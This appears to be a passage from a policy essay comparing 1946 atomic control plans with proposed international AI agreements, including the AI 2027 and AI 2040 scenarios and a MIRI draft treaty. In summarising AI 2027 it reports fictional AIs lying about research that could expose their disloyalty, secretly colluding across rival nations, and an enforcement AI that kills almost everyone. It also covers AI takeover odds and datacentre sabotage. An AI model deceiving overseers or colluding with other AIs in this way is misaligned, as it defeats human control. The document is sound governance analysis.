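The year 1946 was probably the last chance for control on the scale of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, if it was a chance at all. The UN talks stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, dates Truman's decision to go ahead with thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs) to 31 January 1950. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955. In August 1951 a UN committee discussed merging the idle atomic commission with the one on conventional arms. The N.Z. Press Association reported that the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, would support the merger only if the text did not mention the Baruch proposal. The American delegate refused, and the committee adjourned.

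Growing arsenals also made full control harder to check. Inspectors can watch a plant from the day they arrive, but they cannot be sure how much material it made before then or where all of it went. If inspectors in 1957 had accounted for 99 percent of the 5,543 American weapons, the missing 1 percent would have been about 55 bombs, more than the entire American stockpile of 1948. The same 1 percent error in 1946 would have been a small fraction of one bomb. The Soviet Union accepted a version of this point in its own 1955 disarmament proposal, acknowledging that states could evade international control and make atomic weapons in secret.

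Lesser forms of control remained possible, and the main ones came after the monopoly ended. The warhead totals for 1963 and later in the table are from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Year | Step | What it did | What the 1946 plans had that it lacked | American warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Atoms for Peace, a speech by President Eisenhower | Proposed a shared pool of atomic material for peaceful use | International control of all dangerous plants | 1,169 |
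| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Promoted peaceful uses and inspected material placed under its safeguards | Ownership of mines and plants; power over weapons | 5,543 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned tests in the air, under water and in space | Any limit on making or keeping bombs | 28,133 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred further countries from getting the bomb | A commitment by all states to end up without bombs under one system of control | 29,561 |
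| 1972 | First strategic arms agreements | Limited missile launchers and missile defences | Limits on warheads; inspectors | 26,516 |

The Soviet government published no comparable totals. Western estimates put its stockpile at a few thousand warheads in 1963 and well over ten thousand by 1972.

Dwight Eisenhower presented Atoms for Peace to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other atomic material to an international agency, which would store it and share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. He recommended the idea partly because it could start without the irritation and suspicion that a worldwide inspection system would cause. The proposal therefore avoided the question on which the 1946 talks had failed. The Soviet reply was sceptical, and in 1954 Molotov warned the American Secretary of State that spreading power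 reactors would spread the material for bombs, as the American consultants had argued in 1946.

The Soviet Union joined the negotiations anyway, because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. It could inspect only where a state had accepted its help or agreed to its safeguards. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, resisted even those safeguards. The Agency did not own the world's mines, enrichment plants or reactors, and it had no authority over the American and Soviet arsenals.

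The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best example of shared alarm leading to an agreement. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two governments were closer to nuclear war than ever before. The United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, and in return Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles. Ten months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty.

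Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, when people in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout, so the Cuban crisis probably hastened an agreement that was already being negotiated. It did not settle the dispute over inspection. A ban on all tests would have required on-site inspections to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on a number, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty required no inspectors, and underground testing continued.

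The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, but its lead did not let it dictate the terms. A few thousand Soviet warheads, or far fewer, could have destroyed the main American cities. The two countries therefore did not need equal arsenals to reach the 1963 agreement, although equality is one of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have helped in 1946.

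The Non-Proliferation Treaty came closer to the scope of the earlier plans. It distinguishes states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the Agency's inspectors at their civilian plants. On disarmament, the nuclear states promised only to negotiate in good faith, with no date. This resembles the American plan of 1946 stopped partway through its stages, with inspections under way in countries without bombs while the nuclear states kept theirs. The Soviet Union had refused that arrangement when it had no bomb, but in 1968 it was one of the treaty's sponsors. France and China had bombs by then and did not join the treaty until 1992.

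In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting their own strategic weapons. One restricted defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The agreements were possible partly because each side could now count the other's launchers by satellite, without sending anyone across the border. They did not limit warheads, so each side could put several on one missile. The American total rose from 26,516 warheads in 1972 to 28,537 in 1974.

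The United States had earlier cut its stockpile without a treaty. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967 and fell by more than 5,000 over the next four years as the government retired older ones. Clement Zablocki, the congressman who introduced Wu's study in August 1972, hoped that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight, but Wu wrote in the same volume that the negotiations "got nowhere then and have made little progress since". American inspectors gained the right to visit Soviet missile bases only through a 1987 treaty, 41 years after Baruch's speech.

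## How do AI scenarios write the moment when global control becomes possible?

Most AI scenarios place this moment after AI has badly frightened the American government, which then has to decide what to do about China. They give different reasons for China to accept a deal. In some earlier works, the leader is so far ahead that the others must accept its terms. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also gives the United States a lead, but in it both governments make the deal because they fear where the race is taking them.

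### Terms set by the winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a project that got ahead in AI could use its lead to take control of the world. He called the lead it would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other assets that would let it dominate the world completely.

Whether anyone gets such a lead depends largely on how long AI takes to improve from roughly human level to superintelligence. In past races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the nearest rival trailed by a few months to a few years. If the transition takes days, a leader will finish it before a rival six months behind has started, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once.

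Bostrom used the American atomic monopoly as a test case. He thought the United States could have tried to turn it into a single world authority, either by attacking or threatening to attack any rival's atomic programme, or by trading its bombs for a United Nations that had no veto and the only atomic weapons. He presented the Baruch Plan as an attempt at such a trade, and thought it failed because Stalin expected to be outvoted. His explanation leaves out the Soviet objection to the plan's stages, which was at least as serious.

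Bostrom also listed reasons why a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. Its leaders may dislike gambling, misjudge their lead, disagree among themselves or be unwilling to accept the losses involved. The US government in the late 1940s fits this description quite well. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals would have fewer of these restraints. The AI itself might then hold the advantage, and its owners would have no monopoly to trade away. He therefore wanted projects to promise early to share the benefits of AI, while none of them knew it would win and each had little to lose by promising. If he is right, the best time for an agreement is before anyone demonstrates such an AI.

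In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return it would accept rules against the spread of the technology. He doubted that an earlier treaty would hold, because a country that broke it could race to superintelligence before the others could respond. He expected the American government to start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027 and to run its own AI project by 2027 or 2028.

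Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of a year or two, at most about half as long as the American atomic monopoly. He thought that would be enough because he expected that superintelligence could disable even an enemy's nuclear forces. The atomic monopoly never gave the United States comparable power.

### Rivals who are close behind

A government that expects to lose such a race has a reason to stop it while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this point. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the United States began training a model that China thought would let it dominate the world, China could sabotage the training with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the datacentre.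 The United States could do the same to China, so neither would try to build such a model.

This standoff can begin without a signed agreement, and it lasts as long as each side can find and damage the other's projects. To keep it stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

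The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* doubts that deterrence can stop the race. Only the winner would gain supremacy, but everyone would share the risk of extinction, so a government might race even if it thought catastrophe likely. This argument works better against relying on fear of AI than against relying on sabotage, because a government gains nothing from a datacentre its rival has wrecked.

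*AI 2027* (April 2025), the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, also describes a close race. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, discovers that its AI has been lying about research that could expose the AI's disloyalty. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain must decide whether to carry on or go back to a less capable model, while the evidence is frightening but speculative and China is only a few months behind. The story splits into two endings at this point, and the United States and China make a deal in both.

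In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Both countries arm themselves with the help of AI until their AIs negotiate a peace in 2029. The two governments hand its enforcement to a jointly designed system called Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs and later kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of officials and executives pools American compute and builds AI that researchers can check. The United States still reaches superintelligence first, in 2028. It then makes a treaty with China, enforced by new tamper-resistant chips. The Chinese government signs on the advice of its own AI, which is disloyal and has secretly bargained with the American AI for a share of the resources in space.

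In both endings of AI 2027, leaders already depend on AIs to write and police the agreement by the time they sign it. The useful moment for human control comes earlier, in a decision inside OpenBrain that no foreign government takes part in.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticizes the size of the leader's advantage in the scenario. He points out that the leader's powers become almost godlike while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. If the others also improved, the leader could dictate much less. The AI Futures Project later wrote a version with closer competitors, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain's two strongest competitors are one month behind it.

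### The deal of 2029 in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* has several turning points instead of a single event like Hiroshima. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto's (2026) guide to the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the datacentres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, attributes the change of mind to several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model. He adds that officials still feel trapped because analysts keep telling them that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone.

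In 2029 the president declares that the race must end and proposes a joint system of regulation, and China accepts. The first year's measures are crude, so that each side can check them easily:

- Owners of large datacentres, and the firms that supply them, publicly declare their big purchases and sales of chips.
- Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites.
- All new training stops. Companies may go on running the models they already have, and each side fits the other's datacentres with devices that detect new training.
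- Other countries join, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs to a body called the Consortium.

By then each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Hamamoto's account measures compute in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and puts 0.001 percent of the world's total at about 2,800. The total is then about 280 million, and 1 percent of it would be 2.8 million chips, worth about $18 billion. That could supply a very large secret programme, but the authors rely on any such programme being much smaller than the visible ones.

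Training starts again in 2030 under new rules. Companies must publish nearly all their research, though customers' conversations and the trained models stay private. This lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up. AI improves until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium then pauses again. Researchers spend the next five years learning how to make AI trustworthy, and in 2040 a careful advance towards superintelligence begins. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

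Other countries get datacentres, access to the AIs and a share of the new wealth, but the shares are very unequal. In 2032 each American adult receives $45,000 from fees on compute and robots, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The scenario describes this as a concession to political reality.

### Why both governments would sign

The AI Futures Project writes on the scenario's front page that it does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. Yet *A short summary of AI 2040*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which the United States has a "significant lead" over China in 2029, and more compute to extend it. Both statements can be true only if a significant lead still means months, or if the winner's closest competitor is another American company. Either way, the United States does not have a monopoly. China has its own AI companies and chip factories, so an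 American president could not stop superintelligence by closing American plants.

The American lead helps explain why China accepts. Like the United States, China worries about unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls, but it also fears what the Americans might do if they reached superintelligence first. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which favors China because it is behind.

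The Soviet Union was behind in 1946 but refused the Baruch Plan, because Stalin expected to catch up and apparently did not fear the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the same forum, suggests that China might do the same. It puts the current American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident government might not believe that a gap of a few months could ruin it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more. In general, he wrote, the side that is falling behind wants a deal more than the leader does.

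That reply explains why one side would sign, but the leader needs a different reason. Kokotajlo gave one in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published: AI would be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are. Bombs will almost certainly not turn on their owners, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs more likely than not would. A president also could not use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but might be able to do so with superintelligence.

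Plan A differs most from 1946 in how the leading country sees its own advantage. American officials in 1946 expected to hold the bomb safely for years, which made them less willing to give it up. In Plan A, the leading country is frightened by its advantage and gives it up for that reason. If American officials in 2029 did not share Kokotajlo's fear, they would probably bargain much as Baruch did.

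### Enforcement by destroying compute

In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about two hundred times as many as in 2029. If the deal collapsed then, the race would resume at a far faster pace than before. The scenario therefore calls for both sides to lose the new datacentres if the deal ends.

In the scenario, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, an arrangement that is called mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down in 2034, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China destroys the chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, China moves to seize the American datacentres, and the United States destroys the chips there.

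The "strategic balance" of 1946 would have put some plants on each major power's own soil, whereas Plan A puts each power's newest plants close to its rival. Under Plan A, each side is also meant to know where to strike, whereas the old worry was that inspection would reveal targets.

The arrangement answers Henry Wallace's complaint that one side would keep its strength if the stages broke down, at least for hardware. Knowledge is harder to handle, because the United States starts with better methods, publishes them, and cannot take them back. The arrangement is meant to limit this problem by steering progress towards larger training runs and away from cleverer algorithms. Even so, an American negotiator might make the complaint that Wallace made on the Soviet Union's behalf, that his country had to disclose its secrets early.

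Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable datacentres need not produce stability. Nuclear forces deter because enough of them would survive an attack to strike back. A datacentre within a rival's reach is a valuable hostage, and a false alarm might press its owner to act before losing it. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when both are sovereign states.

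*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but nothing comparable shows that an AI is about to escape control, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree.

According to the same critique, the arrangement has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one scene from 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States bans it too. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had a similar gap because it left the timetable to the diplomats. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even this loose arrangement a significant improvement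 on having none. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to put its economy within a rival's reach would want to know how it could safely lose a dispute.

Alexander gives three reasons why the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. First, arms treaties lapse. The last one limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a secret programme with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, the share he thinks might stay hidden, could gain a decisive strategic advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may one day need only the computers of a university laboratory, which nobody could police.

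### Other choices in 2029

Plan A is one of several paths from the same starting point. The estimates below come from Hamamoto's summary. Eli Lifland, a co-author, made those in the third column and stresses that he is not confident in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that AI does not seize control | Chance that the plan happens |
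|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China and spends the longer lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the authors take seriously but expect to collapse within about a decade.

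Plan C contains a failed negotiation that closely resembles the one of 1946. China insists on verifying American compliance for itself, the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its datacentres, and the talks break down. In Plan B, the US president leads a coalition that shares AI with countries that obey its rules. Other governments ask how they could check that Washington was also obeying the rules, but get no satisfactory answer.

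### The scenarios compared

| Work | Trigger | Who leads | What is on offer | Enforcement | How long the chance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI nears human level | Perhaps one project, by enough to dominate the world | Early promises to share the benefits | A single world authority, if one forms | Best before anyone is close; after that, days to decades |
| Aschenbrenner | Washington wakes up in 2026 or 2027 | The United States, ideally by a year or two | Peaceful benefits and non-interference | American superiority | Opens once victory is clear |
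| *AI 2027*, race ending | A leak about a lying AI | The United States, by a few months | Peace between two armed rivals | A jointly built AI, secretly disloyal | Over before the leaders sign |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same leak | The United States, with pooled compute | A treaty after superintelligence exists | Tamper-resistant chips | A short time in 2028 |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Any bid for dominance | Nobody securely | Restraint in return for restraint | Sabotage | As long as both sides can sabotage |
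| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Repeated alarms and the 2028 election | The United States over China, without a monopoly | A joint slowdown and public research | Inspection and loss of compute | Opens in 2029; a decade or two to use it |

Only Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe a leader in a position like that of the United States in 1946, and Aschenbrenner thinks the leader should make no offer to China until the race is effectively over.

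### Why writers choose a turning point

A scenario that includes a treaty needs leaders in a position to sign it. *AI 2040* reduces the politics to a presidential declaration and China's agreement. Campaigners imagine similar scenes with real people. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* states that Xi and Trump must sign such a treaty. Guerreschi hopes to reach the dozen people who could persuade Trump, and notes that Trump was born on the day Baruch presented his plan.

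A turning point also shows the reader a choice. If AI policy changed through hundreds of small decisions, no single one would separate a good ending from a bad one. *AI 2027* marks its branch point, and the web version of *AI 2040* has a button for each plan. Each scenario can then trace different outcomes to one decision.

Writing the moment this way conflates two claims, that people will see the danger and that seeing it will lead them to agree. Hiroshima is good evidence for the first, but the UN talks that followed give little support to the second. Friedman makes a related complaint, that Plan A depends on a political awakening.

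Kokotajlo does not expect an actual agreement to look much like a signing. In the interview he compared Plan A to the cooperation between American and Soviet staffs in the Second World War, who were in constant contact over supplies and invasions while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. Under Plan A, hundreds of Chinese and American officials would telephone each other all the time. He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The first step would then be an American law, which would not require a summit.

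### Scenarios as stress tests

The AI Futures Project defends writing policy as fiction with a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone proposes a policy and then tries to write a detailed, plausible story where it succeeds. The group thinks most AI proposals fail this test because the writer discovers that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed or has bad side effects. It compares the test to American war games about Taiwan and to the scenarios used by intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one member invites competing plans, saying that nobody has publicly worked through any other plan in nearly as much depth.

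Writing a scenario year by year can expose real problems in a plan. A planner who writes only "pause training" may not notice that chips keep accumulating during the pause. A planner who writes out each year has to estimate the compute available in 2034, and that figure shows how dangerous it would be if the pause collapsed. The same exercise in March 1946 might have forced Acheson's consultants to say when the United States would give up its bombs.

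Alexander explains that in *AI 2040* America is wise by narrative fiat, while every other country has to behave believably. The scenario therefore explains much more carefully why China would accept a deal than why an American president would offer one, or keep offering it despite the strong opposition predicted from AI companies. It doesn't test whether officials in Washington would behave this way, though they were a large part of the trouble in 1946.

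Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to criticise drafts of Plan A, called it selective optimism. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ngo's complaint that readers cannot tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Mowshowitz answers that a story has to choose one path, and that the alternative is to tell no stories. The AI Futures Project says on the front page that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and that what follows is a prediction. Its odds of 3–15 percent are a reason not to read the 2029 deal as a forecast. In an interview, Kokotajlo gives 5–20 percent for Plan A or something like it.

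*AI 2027* is a better guide to what its authors expected, because they wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending.

### Forecasts without such a moment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see no such turning point ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. New methods may appear quickly, but firms take much longer to build useful products from them, and people and institutions take longer still to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades. They also reject the idea of a superintelligence that escapes all human control, because they expect people to keep control of the systems around AI.

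In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, no country gains a sudden lead that it could trade away, and no single danger emerges that leaders could sign an agreement against. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and they regard attempts to stop AI from spreading as hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power. If they are right, a government that waited for a turning point like the arrival of the atomic bomb would neglect ordinary regulation, and acting as if that point had come could do harm.

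*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a similar scenario, "The Plateau", among its five. In it, a shortage of useful data limits progress from 2026, American investment stalls, and smaller, cheaper models spread.

Timelines explain much of this disagreement, but far from all of it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like Lee, do not.

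Some writers who expect rapid change conclude from this plot that a plan should be prepared in advance, though they don't count on the treaty. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Byrnes had no such plan ready in December 1945.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes something much smaller than an Atomic Development Authority. He separates governing AI during the transition to advanced systems from governing it afterwards, when governments may work differently. He doubts that ordinary regulators can adapt fast enough, which would leave little time to set rules in a crisis. He also thinks that absolute control of AI development is unattainable and that a "modicum of order" is a better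 aim. Under his proposal, governments would license private bodies to certify AI companies that volunteer. A company that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because the plan doesn't need the agreement of foreign governments, a country could adopt it before the kind of crisis that prompts action in the scenarios.

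## What would an atomic-style control plan for AI contain?

The most detailed plan of this kind treats AI chips like uranium and large training runs like bomb-making. It has no equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. Companies and governments would keep their data centres, and inspectors would monitor their use. Acheson's consultants considered and rejected that arrangement for atomic plants in 1946.

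In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such a treaty in 2025.

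| | American plan of 1946 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Uranium and thorium | AI chips |
| Dangerous activities | Every step from mining to explosives research | Training above a set size, and research that makes training or chips more efficient |
| Owner | The Authority | The present owners |
| Inspection | The Authority's staff, largely while running plants | Inspectors and instruments in data centres, plus national intelligence agencies |
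| Early step | A survey of the world's uranium | A register of chips within 120 days |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes by any member |
| Veto | None over punishment | The United States and China each have one |

### Chips and chip factories

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to the MIRI draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a type of machine those factories need. When critics object that nobody can police software, people who favour control through chips mainly answer that the software needs scarce, traceable hardware.

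The consultants made a similar argument about uranium, and geologists overturned it within a decade by finding more ore. Chips can't be discovered like ore, but they are scarce only because few firms can make them, and a determined government can change that. MIRI's researchers note that China already has a domestic supply chain producing some notable AI chips. They propose banning research into better chips and requiring inspectors to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

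The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The draft would copy Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Existing chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. MIRI's researchers think that intelligence agencies could hardly miss a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They still set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would require larger clusters to be in declared facilities. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.

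### Training and research as dangerous activities

The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the main problems of making a bomb. The MIRI draft similarly defines "dangerous AI activities" to include the steps that lead towards superintelligence as well as the last one. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP (floating-point operations), and sets two thresholds:

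- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned.

MIRI's researchers would rather ban dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They chose a low limit on training compute to leave a margin. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal under that limit.

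The two thresholds fit the limit on chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half their maximum speed, would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. But 1,000 hidden chips running at the same speed would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ in 12 days, and MIRI's researchers are not sure that anyone could find a cluster of that size. One such run would not be a disaster, since it would produce roughly what developers could already make in 2025, but repeated runs with improved methods would be dangerous.

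For that reason the draft also restricts research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft would ban work on making training much more efficient, training a model across scattered sites, and improving chips, but it would permit research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

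MIRI's researchers cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the precedent for this. The Act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and Congress passed it while Baruch and Gromyko were arguing at the United Nations. This part of the draft therefore follows the American policy of secrecy rather than the plan for international control, under which the Authority would have done the dangerous research itself.

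The draft would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them is conceivable. Acheson's consultants expected Americans to find such scrutiny by foreigners obnoxious. The monitoring might also miss a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers.

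### Inspectors without an Authority

Data centres raise one of the problems that led the consultants to reject nationally run plants under inspection. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a banned model, so inspectors have to find out how the chips are used.

The MIRI draft would make a Coalition Technical Body responsible for inspections. Its inspectors could stay on site, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the chips' owner had described it truthfully. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does some of this, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. The consultants considered neither cameras nor seals in 1946.

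As under the Baruch Plan, inspectors would not need to prove intent. A mine outside the Authority's control would have been a violation whatever its purpose, and under the draft, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would still have to detect the training run, which is harder than detecting a mine.

The consultants also warned that a body which only inspected would fall behind the science. MIRI's researchers would deal with this mostly by halting the research. The Technical Body could test models trained between the two thresholds to see whether capabilities were still rising, but it would not develop frontier models itself. Their plan includes something closer to the Authority only at the end, when a globally monitored AI project might be one of the conditions for lifting the halt.

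Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. Both governments would probably insist on this. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably put its secret project in a military facility, where the checks would be weakest.

### The order of steps

The dispute over stages would be easier to settle than in 1946, because both countries would stop large training runs at the same time. Neither would have to open its territory while the other went on building what the treaty was meant to abolish. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that during an American pause, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the lead Washington would give up was small.

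China might still object to the terms. Each country could keep running the models it had already trained, so the one with better models and more chips would keep that advantage during the halt. In 1946 the Soviet Union objected to terms that preserved an American lead even temporarily.

Disclosure would also remain irreversible. A register of data centres is a list of targets, as a list of Soviet plants would have been in 1946. One purpose of concentrating chips in declared sites is to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Large data centres are already visible from their size and power use, so a register would reveal more about smaller and military ones.

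MIRI's researchers considered having countries declare the largest clusters within 10 days and those above 10,000 H100-equivalents in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the easy cases, but a country that cheated would have more time to hide the rest. The draft also has a slower path that begins with transparency measures and builds up to the full treaty.

### Punishment and the veto

Baruch wanted to remove the veto, whereas the MIRI draft gives one to each of the two leading powers. The members of an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree on every positive decision, and either could overrule the Technical Body. In an emergency the Body's director could tighten a threshold without the Council, but only for 30 days.

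If American satellites detected an unexplained power load at a Chinese military site, Washington could ask for an explanation, and Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unconvincing, Washington could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block an inspection of itself.

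This is a veto over inspection, the kind that Acheson thought could wreck a control system. MIRI's researchers modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite voting rule. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop them. To compensate, MIRI's draft relies on other ways to monitor compliance. Each country could use its own satellites and spies, whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad, and inspectors at declared sites would not need a vote.

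If Washington became convinced that China was cheating, it could act alone. The draft permits any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, against activities aimed at superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules apply to countries that never joined, which goes further than anything in Baruch's speech.

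This follows the argument of Baruch's critics, who said that a veto does not stop states from defending themselves. It also makes lesser offences hard to punish. The Council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of some chips, but only by consensus, so China or the United States would have to agree to its own punishment. The other country could respond to a minor breach with a complaint or with its own measures outside the Council. The draft reserves its strongest measures for attempts to build superintelligence.

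MIRI's researchers cite precedents for Protective Actions, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China does, so a clause forbidding retaliation would do little to protect anyone who bombed a Chinese data centre.

### A constitutional convention in place of a treaty

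The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which launched in December 2024, focuses on how governments would write the rules. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) borrows the idea of an extraordinarily bold global organisation from the 1946 plan. It would manage the gravest risks and share the benefits. He blames ordinary treaty-making for the failure of nuclear control since then. He also thinks the United States and China should not write the treaty alone, because other countries would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in drafting.

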